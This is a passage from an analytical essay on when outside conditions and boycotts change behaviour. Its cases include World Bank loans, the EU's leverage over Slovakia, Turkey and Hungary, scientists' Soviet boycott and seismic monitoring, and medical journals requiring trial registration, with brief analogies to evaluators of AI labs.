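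The failed programmes received almost 50% more supervision, but the Bank sent more staff to programmes that were already in trouble, so this doesn't mean that supervision did harm. To separate cause from effect, Dollar and Svensson predicted each loan's staff time from factors that affected staffing but did not themselves affect reform, such as region and population size. They then tested whether the predicted time was associated with success, and found no relationship for preparation or supervision. The number of conditions made no difference either.

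Dollar and Svensson use Zambia as their main example. The Bank approved four adjustment loans to Zambia in the 1980s, worth $212 million, and paid out more than 98% of the money. Its evaluators rated three of the four programmes as failures. Dollar and Svensson argue that the failures were largely predictable, because an unelected government had been in power for a long time in an ethnically divided country. They conclude that the job of donors is "to identify reformers not to create them".

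The study is weaker evidence about the Bank's efforts than about politics. Correcting for cause and effect made the estimates for staff time roughly three times as uncertain, so the Bank's work could have had a moderate effect that the study did not detect. And because every programme in the sample had a loan, Dollar and Svensson could not test whether offering money at all made reform more likely. They thought it might, by letting a sincere reformer make a public commitment that would be damaging to break. The economist Jeffrey Sachs had argued that aid also helps committed reformers keep political support while the changes are painful. Outsiders' terms may likewise do most for people inside a lab who already want the change and need a reason to insist on it.

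### Why lenders kept paying after breaches

The Bank usually paid in full even when a government had not carried out its promises, partly because of the incentives inside aid agencies. Dollar and Svensson quote a former chief economist of Sweden's aid agency, who wrote that agencies measured results by how much money they paid out. An agency that left money unspent could expect a smaller budget the next year. By the time evaluators judged a programme a failure, the people responsible had usually moved to other jobs.

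Lenders also faced pressure from outside. Ravi Kanbur, who had represented the World Bank in Ghana, later recalled being urged to release an instalment with little regard for the conditions. Some of the pressure came from Ghanaian and foreign companies with government contracts, which feared late payment if the Bank's money did not arrive. A donor that cares about a country's poor has a further reason to pay, because stopping the money may hurt the poor more than the government. Economists call this the Samaritan's dilemma. A government that knows donors face these pressures can promise reforms it does not intend to make.

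Svensson (2003), in *Why conditional aid does not work*, proposes changing the donor's incentives instead of the borrower's. The donor would commit its money to a group of countries and divide it according to how well each performed. Suppose an agency has $100 million for two countries. If it has promised each $50 million, punishing one means leaving half the budget unspent. If the money is a common pool, the agency can move funds from the country that broke its promises to the one that kept them, and still spend everything. The recipients could defeat the scheme by agreeing not to compete, and Svensson expected resistance from agency managers, who would lose some of their discretion. An evaluator with more requests from labs than it has staff is already close to the position of a donor with a common pool, since it gives up less by leaving one lab if it can put the same people to work at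 another.

### Later evidence on policy loans

After these criticisms, the World Bank made fewer loans with several instalments and more single payments for reforms governments had already completed. These payments were often part of a series in which the two sides could adjust the terms each time. The Bank also reduced the average number of conditions.

In *Is It the Journey That Matters?*, Moll and Smets (2018) found better results for 1998 to 2015. They classified 21,509 policy actions attached to the Bank's loans since 1980 and compared them with two measures of the quality of economic policy. Policy improved more in years when a government took at least one relevant action under a Bank loan, but further actions made no difference. The early years of a government's relationship with the Bank seemed the most productive, perhaps because governments made the most important reforms first.

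This finding qualifies the older pessimism but does not disprove Dollar and Svensson's argument. Moll worked for the World Bank, whose staff also produced one of the two measures, though the other came from the Heritage Foundation. The method accounts for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide events, but it is less able to rule out that governments went to the Bank for a loan because they had just decided to reform, as Dollar and Svensson would predict. In both studies, adding conditions achieved little.

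The record at the IMF is also mixed. A 2005 IMF review found that the Fund was granting waivers for structural reforms as often as before, although governments had become more likely to carry out the waived reforms eventually. In 2018 the IMF Independent Evaluation Office reported a modest improvement in compliance, but was still concerned that governments did not regard the programmes as their own. Boston University's 2026 evidence review, *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, reports that countries aligned with the IMF's Western shareholders are more likely to get loans with easier terms. A government that expects such favours has less reason to fear a refusal.

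Complying with bad terms can also do harm. When the IMF's board finished its latest review of loan conditions in September 2026, Oxfam's *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era"* (2026) criticised the Fund for favouring large spending cuts at the start of a programme, which the charity said would put the burden on ordinary people.

### When the promise of EU membership worked

The EU could offer the formerly communist countries of central and eastern Europe more than a loan. Membership would give them access to a rich market, large subsidies and a vote on European law. To qualify, a country had to have stable democratic institutions, a working market economy and the ability to apply existing EU law. Eight of these countries joined in 2004, along with Cyprus and Malta, and Bulgaria and Romania followed in 2007.

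Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004), in *Governance by Conditionality*, used case studies from several countries and policy areas to explain when these terms worked. In their external incentives model, a government adopts EU rules when the reward outweighs the domestic cost of compliance. The reward has to be large and reasonably near, and the government must believe that it will be admitted if it complies (the assurance in the bargaining model) and excluded if it doesn't (the threat). Clear demands help because the government knows what it has to do and can less easily pretend to have done it. Looking back on the research, they reported that EU influence had been limited and selective before the offer of membership, and that conditions became the main driver of change afterwards. Domestic cost mattered most for demands about democracy and human rights, while clarity mattered most for technical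 rules.

Slovakia shows how much the domestic political risks of compliance can matter. Vladimír Mečiar, prime minister for most of the years from 1992 to 1998, ran an increasingly authoritarian government. The EU formally protested in 1994 and 1995. In 1996 Mečiar's allies in parliament expelled a member who had left his party. In 1997 the European Commission, the EU's executive, found that Slovakia was the only one of the ten formerly communist applicants to fail on democratic grounds. EU leaders then invited five of the others to begin membership talks and left Slovakia out. The reward was large and the threat to withhold it was real, but Mečiar did not change course, because governing democratically would have endangered his hold on power.

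Mečiar's party narrowly came first in the election of September 1998 but could not form a majority. Four opposition parties took office under Mikuláš Dzurinda, including the party of the Hungarian minority, so the new government could much more easily meet the demand to protect minority rights. Slovakia passed a law on minority languages in 1999, began membership talks in February 2000 and joined the EU with its neighbours in 2004.

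The EU's terms clearly shaped what Dzurinda's government did and how fast. It is less certain that they contributed to Mečiar's defeat. The political scientist Milada Vachudova has argued that EU pressure strengthened liberal opposition parties, but Slovak voters were also unhappy about unemployment and corruption. Whether or not the terms helped defeat Mečiar, they worked through a change of government, which is consistent with Dollar and Svensson's research on loans.

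The EU's promise of membership lost credibility in Turkey. After the EU recognised Turkey as a candidate in 1999, the Turkish parliament abolished the death penalty, reduced the army's formal political role and allowed some broadcasting in Kurdish. Membership talks opened in October 2005, but the EU did not guarantee their outcome and allowed for permanent limits on the movement of Turkish workers. France had just changed its constitution to require a referendum on later enlargements. Nicolas Sarkozy, who became French president in 2007, openly opposed Turkish membership, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, preferred a looser partnership.

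The dispute over Cyprus made matters worse. In April 2004 Turkish Cypriots voted for a United Nations plan to reunite the island and Greek Cypriots voted against it, but the Greek Cypriot government joined the EU a week later and gained a veto over Turkey's membership talks. Turkey refused to open its ports to Cypriot ships, so in December 2006 the EU froze eight of the 35 chapters of the talks. Turkey eventually opened 16 chapters and provisionally closed only one. In 2018 EU governments declared that the talks had come to a standstill.

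Turkish reforms slowed as membership became less likely, which fits the external incentives model. But the reforms were also becoming less attractive to Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's governing party. Early ones had weakened the army, a rival of the party, while later ones would have put limits on Erdoğan. A more believable promise of membership might have kept reform going for longer, but it's hard to know how much longer.

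### Hungary after it joined

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier had doubted that the changes would last, because candidates had often adopted rules only superficially. Once a country had joined, the EU could no longer threaten to keep it out. To preserve some leverage over Bulgaria and Romania, the EU kept monitoring their courts after they joined in 2007, and in 2008 it withheld some funds from Bulgaria. But the monitoring lasted until 2023, which suggests it was a poor substitute for the threat of exclusion.

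Hungary had joined in 2004 as one of the more successful reformers. After Viktor Orbán returned to power in 2010, his government weakened the courts and brought much of the media under the control of its allies. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights, but only if all the other members first agree that the member has seriously and persistently breached the EU's values. For years Hungary could count on Poland's government to block this, and membership had also given Hungary vetoes of its own.

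The EU still paid Hungary large sums every year. Under a regulation in force since January 2021, member governments need only a weighted majority in the Council to suspend payments when breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU's budget. In December 2022 the Council used the regulation to freeze about €6.3 billion, or 55% of the money for three programmes of cohesion funding, the EU's support for poorer regions. It also barred new EU funding for universities run by public interest trusts, whose boards included political allies of Orbán. This cut many students off from the Erasmus+ exchange programme, although they had no say in what the government did.

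Other rules blocked more money. Countries must respect fundamental rights to receive cohesion funding, and Hungary's share of the EU's pandemic recovery fund depended on reforms to its courts and anti-corruption controls. By 2025 most of the €28 billion due to Hungary was still unavailable, according to Euronews' *EU to release €545 million of frozen funds for Hungary*.

Orbán did make one substantial concession, a reform of Hungary's judiciary in 2023. On 13 December the Commission declared the reform sufficient and unblocked €10.2 billion. EU leaders were due to meet the next day, and Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) notes that Hungary had indicated it would link its decisions on Ukraine to its EU money. A target that also has something to withhold can set conditions of its own. At the summit, Orbán left the room so that the others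 could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said it was paying for judicial reform, but the timing made it look as though it was also paying for Orbán's cooperation, and the European Parliament took the Commission to court over the decision.

The largest changes came after Péter Magyar defeated Orbán in the election of April 2026. Magyar had campaigned on promising to recover the money, according to Euronews' *Hungary says it has met all conditions* (2026). In May, he and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed on terms for €16.4 billion. Hungary would lose the recovery money if it did not carry out the plan by the end of August. Hungary's government says it amended more than 100 pieces of legislation in a few months. It gave more power to the Integrity Authority, an anti-corruption body, and tightened the rules on conflicts of interest.

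| Money in the May 2026 agreement | Main terms | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| €4.2 billion in cohesion funds frozen in 2022 | Action on corruption, public contracts and conflicts of interest | The Council released it in October |
| €10 billion from the recovery fund | 127 milestones and targets, including judicial independence | The Commission judged 126 of them met in November, but had not made its final assessment |
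| €2.2 billion in other cohesion funds | Academic freedom, including a gradual end to the public interest trusts | Release depends on further reforms, under the May agreement |

The €4.2 billion is smaller than the €6.3 billion frozen in 2022 because part of the money expired. Under EU rules, suspended commitments lapse after about two years, and Hungary lost roughly €1 billion this way at the end of 2024. A second loss of similar size a year later would account for the rest of the gap. These deadlines made the threat more credible because Hungary was losing money without any new decision to punish it.

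When the Commission proposed lifting the 2022 measures, von der Leyen said this showed that "reforms deliver results", as Xinhua's *EU Commission proposes unlocking 4.2 billion euros in frozen funds for Hungary* (2026) reports. The freeze certainly influenced the content and speed of Magyar's laws, many of which responded to specific EU demands, and it gave him a concrete promise to make to voters. But he had other reasons to fight corruption, and Orbán had not made most of the same reforms in more than three years under the freeze.

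The remaining dispute over the €10 billion is small. The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark* (2026) reports that the Commission considered one milestone, an interim report on the effectiveness of tax rules, only partly met. Hungary has two months to respond, and the Commission may reduce the payment in proportion. Like the narrower American sanctions on China, a proportionate penalty is more credible than an all-or-nothing rule, which would have forced the Commission either to withhold €10 billion over one report or to ignore the breach.

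It is too early to know whether the reforms will last. Three members of the European Parliament visited Budapest in the autumn and agreed that the new laws largely met the conditions, but Freund (2026), in *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden*, cautioned that it remained to be seen whether they would work in practice. The EU will have much less influence once it has paid out the recovery money, which is a single payment, like a philanthropic grant paid to a lab all at once. It will keep more leverage through cohesion funds, which it pays out over many years and can suspend again.

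## Scientists who refused to work with the Soviet Union, and scientists who did not

Western scientists could withhold only their cooperation from the Soviet Union, not loans or memberships. From 1979, thousands withheld it on behalf of persecuted Soviet colleagues. Others kept working with Soviet institutions, and in 1986 a group of Americans set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site.

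### The moratorium of 1979 to 1987

In 1975 the Soviet Union and 34 other governments signed the Helsinki Accords, promising among other things to respect human rights. The physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow to monitor whether the Soviet government kept its promises, and the computer specialist Anatoly Shcharansky joined him. In 1978 Soviet courts sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile, and Shcharansky to 13 years' detention. In response, physicists at Berkeley formed Scientists for Orlov and Shcharansky, or SOS.

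In *Physicists and the Eternal Struggle for Human Rights*, Sessler (1995) recalls that the founders had strong misgivings about choosing a boycott, because refusing to exchange ideas goes against scientific tradition. They expected it to work because Soviet science needed foreign contact to stay first-rate.

More than 2,400 American scientists, including 13 Nobel laureates, signed the first pledge. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, most of them promised to withhold all personal cooperation until the Soviet government released both men. Some promised only to stay away from conferences in the Soviet Union and to oppose any expansion of exchange programmes, and might remain in existing ones. Everyone could see whether the Soviet government had met the main demand, which was not true of the "overall significant progress" that Clinton later asked of China.

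On 22 January 1980 the Soviet authorities exiled Andrei Sakharov to Gorky, some 400 kilometres east of Moscow. Sakharov had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, won the Nobel Peace Prize for his human-rights work, and just criticised the invasion of Afghanistan. SOS added Sakharov's name to its own and wrote a second pledge, open to scientists in any country, which its secretary published in *Letters to the Editor* (Siegelman, 1980). Signatories pledged not to visit the Soviet Union or welcome Soviet scientists to their laboratories from 12 May 1980 until the end of a conference in Madrid on compliance with the Helsinki Accords. They could still contact Soviet scientists personally to promote human rights and peace. SOS promised to send the list of signatories to Brezhnev and the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

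The second pledge therefore ended on a date rather than when anyone was released. But the Madrid conference, which opened in November 1980, lasted until 1983. Rhéaume (1999), in *Science et droits de l'homme*, a history of Western support for Sakharov, reports that SOS then continued the moratorium without systematically asking its signatories to renew their promise. In practice it again demanded the release of named people. SOS suspended the moratorium on 17 February 1987, eight weeks after Sakharov returned to Moscow, and later disbanded. SOS stopped when it got what it had asked for, whereas Senator Jackson had kept his trade amendment after Moscow stopped collecting the exit tax.

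By October 1980, 7,900 scientists from 44 countries had signed the SOS pledge, including 32 Nobel laureates and 187 members of the US National Academy of Sciences. The chairman of SOS, Morris Pripstein, estimated that later signatures brought the total to slightly above 10,000. About half of the 7,900 were American. The physicist Lawrence Cranberg complained that this was barely 1% of the country's scientists, but only a small minority of American scientists worked with Soviet colleagues, and the share who signed was probably much higher among them. Each promise took effect whether or not others joined, unlike the threshold pledges that AI researchers have discussed.

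SOS collected figures on travel between the two countries.

| Scientists travelling | 1979, full year | 1980, first half |
|---|---|---|
| Americans on short visits to the Soviet Union | 783 | 72 |
| Soviets on short visits to the United States | 662 | 117 |
| Americans on long stays in the Soviet Union | 12 | 2 |
| Soviets on long stays in the United States | 58 | 5 |

Short visits by Americans fell to less than a fifth of their 1979 rate. The moratorium can't account for all of the drop, since the second pledge took effect only in mid-May. The invasion of Afghanistan had already damaged relations, and the Heritage Foundation's *US Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* (1986) notes that Washington let the general exchange agreement expire because of the invasion.

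It is even harder to show that the boycott damaged Soviet science. Sessler and a colleague, Rita La Brie, found that citations to 58 leading Soviet journals fell 11%, from 86,737 in 1975 to 77,130 in 1981, while citations to the rest of the world's journals rose 12%. But the first pledge came four years into that period, and Sessler and La Brie themselves listed other possible causes, such as secret military research and discrimination against Jewish students.

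### The National Academy of Sciences suspends its joint meetings

The US National Academy of Sciences had run an official exchange with its Soviet counterpart since 1959. In 1973, when the Soviet press was attacking Sakharov, the Academy's president, Philip Handler, warned that continued harassment would put cooperation between the two academies in doubt. Rhéaume credits the warning with easing the campaign, although the attacks resumed after Sakharov won the Nobel Prize in 1975.

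After Andrei Sakharov was exiled to Gorky, the US National Academy of Sciences polled its 1,280 members. Only 301 replied, and about three-quarters of those favoured boycotting official exchanges. The Academy's council then voted by 10 to 3 to suspend joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new projects for six months. *US academy suspends exchanges with Soviet Union*, a report in *Nature* from March 1980, says the first event affected was a conference on how laser beams interact with matter. Members could still decide for themselves whether to deal with Soviet colleagues.

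The US Academy soon tried to renew contact with Soviet scientists. The Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) reproduces, in translation, Communist Party papers that describe its proposals and were copied by the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. In June and August 1980 the Academy suggested talks between scientists on arms control and international security. Its foreign secretary thought these could help restore the meetings that the Academy had broken off. In December the party's Central Committee agreed to preliminary talks in Moscow the following month, while Sakharov was still in Gorky.

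The academies later returned to a general programme of exchanges. Mervis, in *U.S. Academy Encouraged By New Pact With Soviets*, describes a two-year agreement followed by a nearly identical five-year one, which Handler's successor, Frank Press, signed in Moscow. Press said Gorbachev's reforms had been visible in the discussions.

The Academy was less consistent than SOS. It was punishing Moscow over Sakharov while offering talks that did not depend on his release. It had a good reason for the exception, since the talks might reduce the danger of nuclear war. But the exception also showed Soviet officials which kind of cooperation the Americans were least willing to lose.

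### Protecting colleagues or isolating them

In January 1980, *Nature* wrote that it would be ironic to defend Sakharov by giving up the international exchanges he believed in, but futile to pretend that his treatment made no difference. Britain's Royal Society at first preferred to keep talking, on the grounds that it was more likely to be heard if it maintained contact. Within a month its president, Lord Todd, told Soviet delegates at a conference in Hamburg that scientific cooperation had little future unless their government changed its behaviour.

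Critics of the boycott objected that it hurt Soviet researchers who had done nothing wrong and had no say in how the state treated dissidents. Jean-Pierre Merlo, a French physicist with communist sympathies, also argued that it would deepen the division of the world into two blocs. The president of the Soviet Academy, Anatoly Aleksandrov, insisted that his country did not need Western cooperation, though he would have said this whether or not it was true.

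The best reply to the first objection came from Soviet scientists. Within weeks of the first pledge, SOS received a smuggled letter of praise from Sakharov and the mathematician Naum Meiman, written on behalf of many dissidents. A department head at a major Soviet institute, speaking anonymously to a French colleague, said a firm and lasting boycott was necessary even though it would be very inconvenient for Soviet scientists. These supporters were not a representative sample, but some of them stood to lose contacts of their own.

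Some scientists tried to target their pressure more precisely. Georges Charpak, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN, proposed attending Soviet conferences and protesting from the platform, while refusing to work with physicists known as party activists. His group invited specific Soviet speakers to its own conferences. If the authorities kept a speaker at home and offered a substitute, the group declined the substitute and used the time to discuss human rights in the Soviet Union. The Federation of American Scientists encouraged its members to "adopt" Sakharov, which meant refusing to cooperate with the Soviet government until it released him.

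How much scientists were willing to give up depended on what they got from Soviet colleagues. French cooperation with the Soviet Union stopped almost completely in biology but continued nearly as before in space research, where the Soviets were strong. American physicists who advised on arms control, such as Herbert York and Wolfgang Panofsky, could not boycott the people they had to negotiate with. Both supporters and opponents of a boycott could cite Sakharov. In 1982 he wrote that peace and disarmament took absolute priority over other problems, but he had also dismissed the fear that speaking up for human rights would harm arms talks.

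SOS did not want the American government to decide for scientists whether to work with the Soviet Union. In 1980 Representative George Brown proposed tying federal money for scientists' trips there to the freedom that Moscow allowed its own researchers. Pripstein argued that the proposal would make the scientists' protest less credible, since Moscow could dismiss it as government policy. Congress dropped the proposal.

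### The releases of 1986

| Date | The boycott | The scientists and diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 2,400 Americans sign the first pledge | Orlov and Shcharansky are in detention |
| January to May 1980 | The US Academy suspends joint meetings and the second pledge takes effect | Moscow exiles Sakharov |
| 1985 | The moratorium continues | Gorbachev takes power in March and meets Reagan in November |
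| February 1986 | The moratorium continues | Shcharansky leaves in a prisoner exchange |
| October 1986 | The moratorium continues | Orlov leaves for the United States; Reagan and Gorbachev meet in Reykjavik |
| December 1986 | The moratorium continues | Sakharov returns to Moscow |
| February 1987 | SOS suspends the moratorium | Moscow pardons about 140 other political prisoners |

The boycott ran for about seven years before Moscow released any of the three, and then all three were free within eleven months. The timing suggests that Gorbachev's change of policy was the main cause, as do the pardons of February 1987, most of which went to people no scientists' pledge had named.

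Soviet records show that party leaders took SOS seriously. According to the guide to the Hoover Institution's *Scientists For Sakharov, Orlov and Shcharansky records*, the Central Committee's Secretariat commissioned a major article in *Pravda* attacking the group's first pledge. The Hoover Institution (1998) also holds a copy of a 1979 Central Committee report on ways to counteract the group. But these documents show that SOS irritated Moscow, which responded with propaganda rather than a concession.

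The records suggest that diplomacy freed Orlov. In August 1986 the KGB arrested Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist, after the United States had arrested a Soviet employee of the United Nations for spying. *Notes from the Politburo Session* (Chernyaev, 1986) records a discussion on 22 September of Reagan's terms for a summit in Reykjavik. Reagan wanted the Soviets to resolve the Daniloff case and respond positively to a list of dissidents headed by Sakharov. Gorbachev was willing to free Daniloff and to let Orlov go within a month, but no more. He did not mention the scientists' boycott. SOS may still have helped indirectly, because years of publicity had made Orlov and Sakharov obvious names for such a list.

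Sakharov's case is less clear. The Politburo approved his return on 1 December. Eight days later Yegor Ligachev of the Politburo, together with the head of the KGB and the new president of the Soviet Academy, set out the arguments in a memo, which the Bukovsky Archive's *Release Sakharov & Bonner* (2017) publishes in part. They wrote that his return would have "fewer political costs now than his continued isolation in Gorky", mentioned continuing Western interest in his case, and hoped that scientific work would keep him out of politics. The published extracts do not mention the moratorium.

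The memo may not give Gorbachev's real reasons. Glezin (2025), in *Andrei Sakharov's Historic Letter to Mikhail Gorbachev*, quotes Andrei Grachev, a party official who helped prepare the case for Sakharov's release. Grachev recalled that he and his colleagues could not call the exile unlawful in front of hardliners, so they argued that it was no longer expedient. If he is right, the memo is better evidence of what would persuade a reluctant Politburo than of why Gorbachev acted. Even then, Western attention was useful to the people who wanted Sakharov freed.

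The participants disagreed about why Sakharov was released. When he stepped off the train in Moscow, he thanked the scientists, statesmen, friends and relatives who had defended him, according to Papers Past's *Unrepentant Sakharov returns to Moscow*. He also credited Western academies with his release, according to the National Library of Medicine's summary of a letter by Press. His wife, Elena Bonner, credited Western scientists and politicians along with three reformers in the Politburo. Gorbachev said the release was simply part of his move towards democracy. Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest allies, claimed that outside pressure had only caused delays: "The more pressure there was, the sharper our reaction."

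All of them had reasons to remember it as they did. A freed prisoner wants to thank his supporters, and reformers prefer to say they acted on principle. Glezin sides with Gorbachev and Yakovlev, while Rhéaume considers the scientists' protests crucial. Bonner's account, in which outside pressure strengthened officials who already wanted a change, fits the documents best. World Bank loans seem to have helped committed reformers in a similar way. If Bonner is right, the boycott could achieve little under Brezhnev, because nobody with power wanted to use it.

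### American seismic monitors at the Soviet test site

While SOS was still boycotting Soviet institutions, other Americans were negotiating with them. Gorbachev had halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it doubted it could detect Soviet cheating. Underground explosions shake the earth much as earthquakes do, and seismometers close to a test site can detect far smaller explosions than seismometers abroad.

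In May 1986 scientists from both sides met in Moscow to discuss the problem. Frank von Hippel, who had led the Federation of American Scientists when it urged its members to adopt Sakharov, helped organise the meeting. On 28 May the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private environmental group in New York, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) states that the main aim was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. The Americans would set up three monitoring stations around the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists would set up three around the American site in Nevada.

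The Soviet government had resisted foreign monitoring on its territory for decades. The agreement was for one year, and American scientists would take turns staying at the stations in pairs. The Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists* reports that the stations could be within 125 miles of the Soviet site. American university researchers had the first one in place on 9 July, six weeks after the signing, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* by Berger, Brune and colleagues.

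Both sides got something they wanted. The Americans learned how seismic waves travel through the rock around Semipalatinsk, which improved estimates of the size of Soviet tests. The Soviet government got publicity for its halt in testing, and the Central Committee ordered an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the seismic stations. One American seismologist said he strongly suspected that Soviet motives were not just scientific, but that this did not stop the scientists from doing valuable work.

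The Soviet Union still controlled access, and when it resumed testing in February 1987, it had the Americans switch off their instruments during the explosions. An outside evaluator would have a similar problem if an AI lab could close its systems to them whenever something important was happening. Even so, Soviet-American cooperation grew. In September 1987, 14 American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions near the test site to check how well the stations worked. The two governments measured nuclear tests at each other's sites in 1988, and in 1989 an NRDC team took radiation readings from a nuclear warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea.

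NRDC succeeded partly because its terms dealt with the cooperation itself, including where the stations would be and who would staff them. It asked for nothing that threatened the Soviet leadership, and Gorbachev was eager to prove that a test ban could work. The same offer would probably have failed five years earlier, so it is difficult to credit either strategy, rather than Gorbachev's arrival, with the breakthroughs of 1986. Still, the project shows that scientists could obtain real access without first demanding Sakharov's release, and that dealing with the Soviet Academy did not prevent his return seven months later.

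### The academic boycotts of South Africa and Russia

In 1965, 496 academics at 34 British universities signed a declaration against apartheid and pledged not to take posts at South African universities that practised racial discrimination. The boycott later spread to conferences, journals and visits. *Out in the Cold* (Haricombe and Lancaster, 1995) surveyed scholars in South Africa about its effects. The scholars reported refused invitations and difficulty getting some publications, but found the boycott more of a nuisance than a serious barrier to their research. Many could get the same material through other contacts, so what foreign academics withheld was fairly easy to replace.

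The boycott may have had more influence by showing disapproval than by causing material loss. Its contribution to the end of apartheid is almost impossible to separate from that of trade and financial sanctions and of resistance inside the country. It also divided opponents of apartheid. When the organisers of the 1986 World Archaeological Congress in Southampton excluded South Africans, some archaeologists withdrew in protest because the ban covered the regime's opponents as well as its supporters.

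Western institutions cut their ties with Russia much faster after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Within days, Germany's main research organisations froze official cooperation, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its partnership with a Russian university it had helped found, and the International Mathematical Union moved its St Petersburg congress online. Many of these measures targeted institutions and left individual contacts alone, as the US Academy's had in 1980. The distinction soon made sense, because thousands of Russian scientists signed an open letter against the war, while more than 200 university heads signed a statement supporting it.

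CERN declined to renew its cooperation agreement with the Soviet Union in 1982, and it later made a similar decision about Russia, whose agreement ended on 30 November 2024. By that date, the cuts in scientific cooperation had not visibly changed Russia's conduct of the war in Ukraine. This is a weak test of boycotts in general, because much heavier economic sanctions had not stopped the war either. The end of the agreement affected about 500 scientists at Russian institutions, but CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international centre near Moscow.

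The cuts also hurt the countries that imposed them. López-Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an increasingly biased view on Arctic change*, examined a network of research stations that had lost contact with its Russian members. Russia has nearly half of the Arctic's land. Without the Russian stations, the network represented Arctic conditions much less accurately, and some of the resulting errors were as large as the changes scientists expect from global warming by the end of the century.

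## Medical journals that would not publish unregistered trials

Scientists who cut ties with Soviet or Russian colleagues gave up some of their own research to do it. The editors of leading medical journals could make a threat that was easier to carry out. They receive far more papers than they can publish, so they lose little by rejecting one, while its authors may badly want it published. In 2004 a group of these editors used that position to stop companies and universities from running clinical trials in secret.

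### What the editors demanded

Before 2005, a company could often run a clinical trial, which tests a treatment on human volunteers, without telling the public that it existed. The company could also leave the results unpublished if they were bad for its drug. If a drug beat a placebo in two of five trials and the company published only those two, doctors would see a drug that had succeeded every time. In *Clinical Trial Registration*, DeAngelis, Drazen and colleagues (2004) admitted that journals contributed to the problem, because editors also preferred favourable results. They thought that results were especially likely to stay hidden when they threatened someone's financial interests.

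A public register lets outsiders see that the other three trials took place. It also helps them catch researchers who change a trial's primary outcome, the measure chosen in advance to judge the treatment. If researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless drug, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% test of statistical significance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. They could then claim they had planned to study that outcome, unless a dated register entry named a different one.

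The American government opened a register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. But the law behind it covered only trials of new drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions, and most other registration was voluntary. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, would consider a trial for publication only if its organisers had entered it in a free public register run by a non-profit body. Trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005 had to register by the time the first patient joined. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005.

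Editors could check the main requirement by comparing the date of registration with the date of first enrolment. Authors had ten months' notice, and those who had started trials under the old rules could still comply during the grace period. Because the 11 journals acted together, an author with an unregistered trial could not simply submit the paper to the closest competing journal.

The most effective part of the design was probably its timing. A company has to decide whether to register a trial before it knows the result, and if it doesn't register, it gives up the chance to publish a success in a leading journal. Companies usually hope for success, so they have a reason to register every trial, even though they can then no longer hide the existence of a failure. If the editors had accepted registration after the results were in, companies could have registered only their successes. The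 grace period was weaker because some organisers already had an idea of how their trials were going.

The editors also made the rule easy to comply with. By May 2005, when De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues published *Update on Trials Registration*, they had settled on 20 items of information, such as the treatment, the planned number of patients and the primary outcome. They exempted the earliest safety trials, and for two years let each editor decide whether to accept unregistered exploratory studies. Companies still worried that register entries would reveal their plans to competitors. The editors did not extend the rule to early safety trials until July 2008, when registration had become routine.

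### The rush to register in 2005

Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted 13,153 studies in the register on 20 May and 22,714 on 11 October, an increase of 73%. Most of the increase came in the weeks immediately around the 13 September deadline. The number of treatment trials registered by companies rose from 2,064 to 4,734, and the number registered by universities, foundations and similar bodies from 273 to 4,825.

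Companies were also under pressure from elsewhere. New York's attorney general had sued GlaxoSmithKline in June 2004 for concealing trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children. Three weeks after the editors' announcement, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because the drug raised the risk of heart attacks. Congress was considering a broader registration law, and BioCentury's *Journals to require trial registration* (2004) reported that the American drug industry's trade association was about to open its own trials database. These events may have made companies more willing to disclose their trials, but they don't explain why so many registered in the same few weeks, or why universities did too. Existing law doesn't explain the increase either, because 45% of the company trials added between May and October were outside the category of new-drug studies that had to be registered by law,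 compared with 4% of those already registered in May.

The count cannot show what share of trials complied, because nobody knew how many trials there were. Viergever and Li's *Trends in global clinical trial registration* (2015) reports that worldwide registrations jumped from 3,294 in 2004 to 15,752 in 2005, but part of that increase was a one-time backlog of trials that had begun in earlier years. Registrations did not fall back afterwards, and reached 23,384 in 2013. In India and Japan they grew strongly only after local measures to encourage and enforce registration, so a rule made by a few mostly Western journals was not enough everywhere.

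Many of the early entries were also uninformative. In May 2005, 120 of Merck's 132 entries had a phrase such as "investigational drug" in the field for the drug's name, which American law already required companies to fill in. The editors publicly complained about such entries that month and warned that they would treat them as inadequate. By October only one of Merck's 184 entries had this fault, but 21% of GlaxoSmithKline's and 11% of Pfizer's still did. Companies were slower to commit to a primary outcome. Zarin and colleagues examined 657 descriptions of primary outcomes from the ten largest drug companies and found that only 31% gave both a specific measure and when researchers would take it.

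### Late registration and changed outcomes

Three years after the deadline, many published trials were still not adequately registered. *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) examined 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology, all from leading general and specialist journals. It counted a trial as adequately registered if its organisers had registered it before it ended and clearly specified the primary outcome. This standard was more lenient than the editors' rule, but only 147 trials (45.5%) met it. Another 89 were not registered at all.

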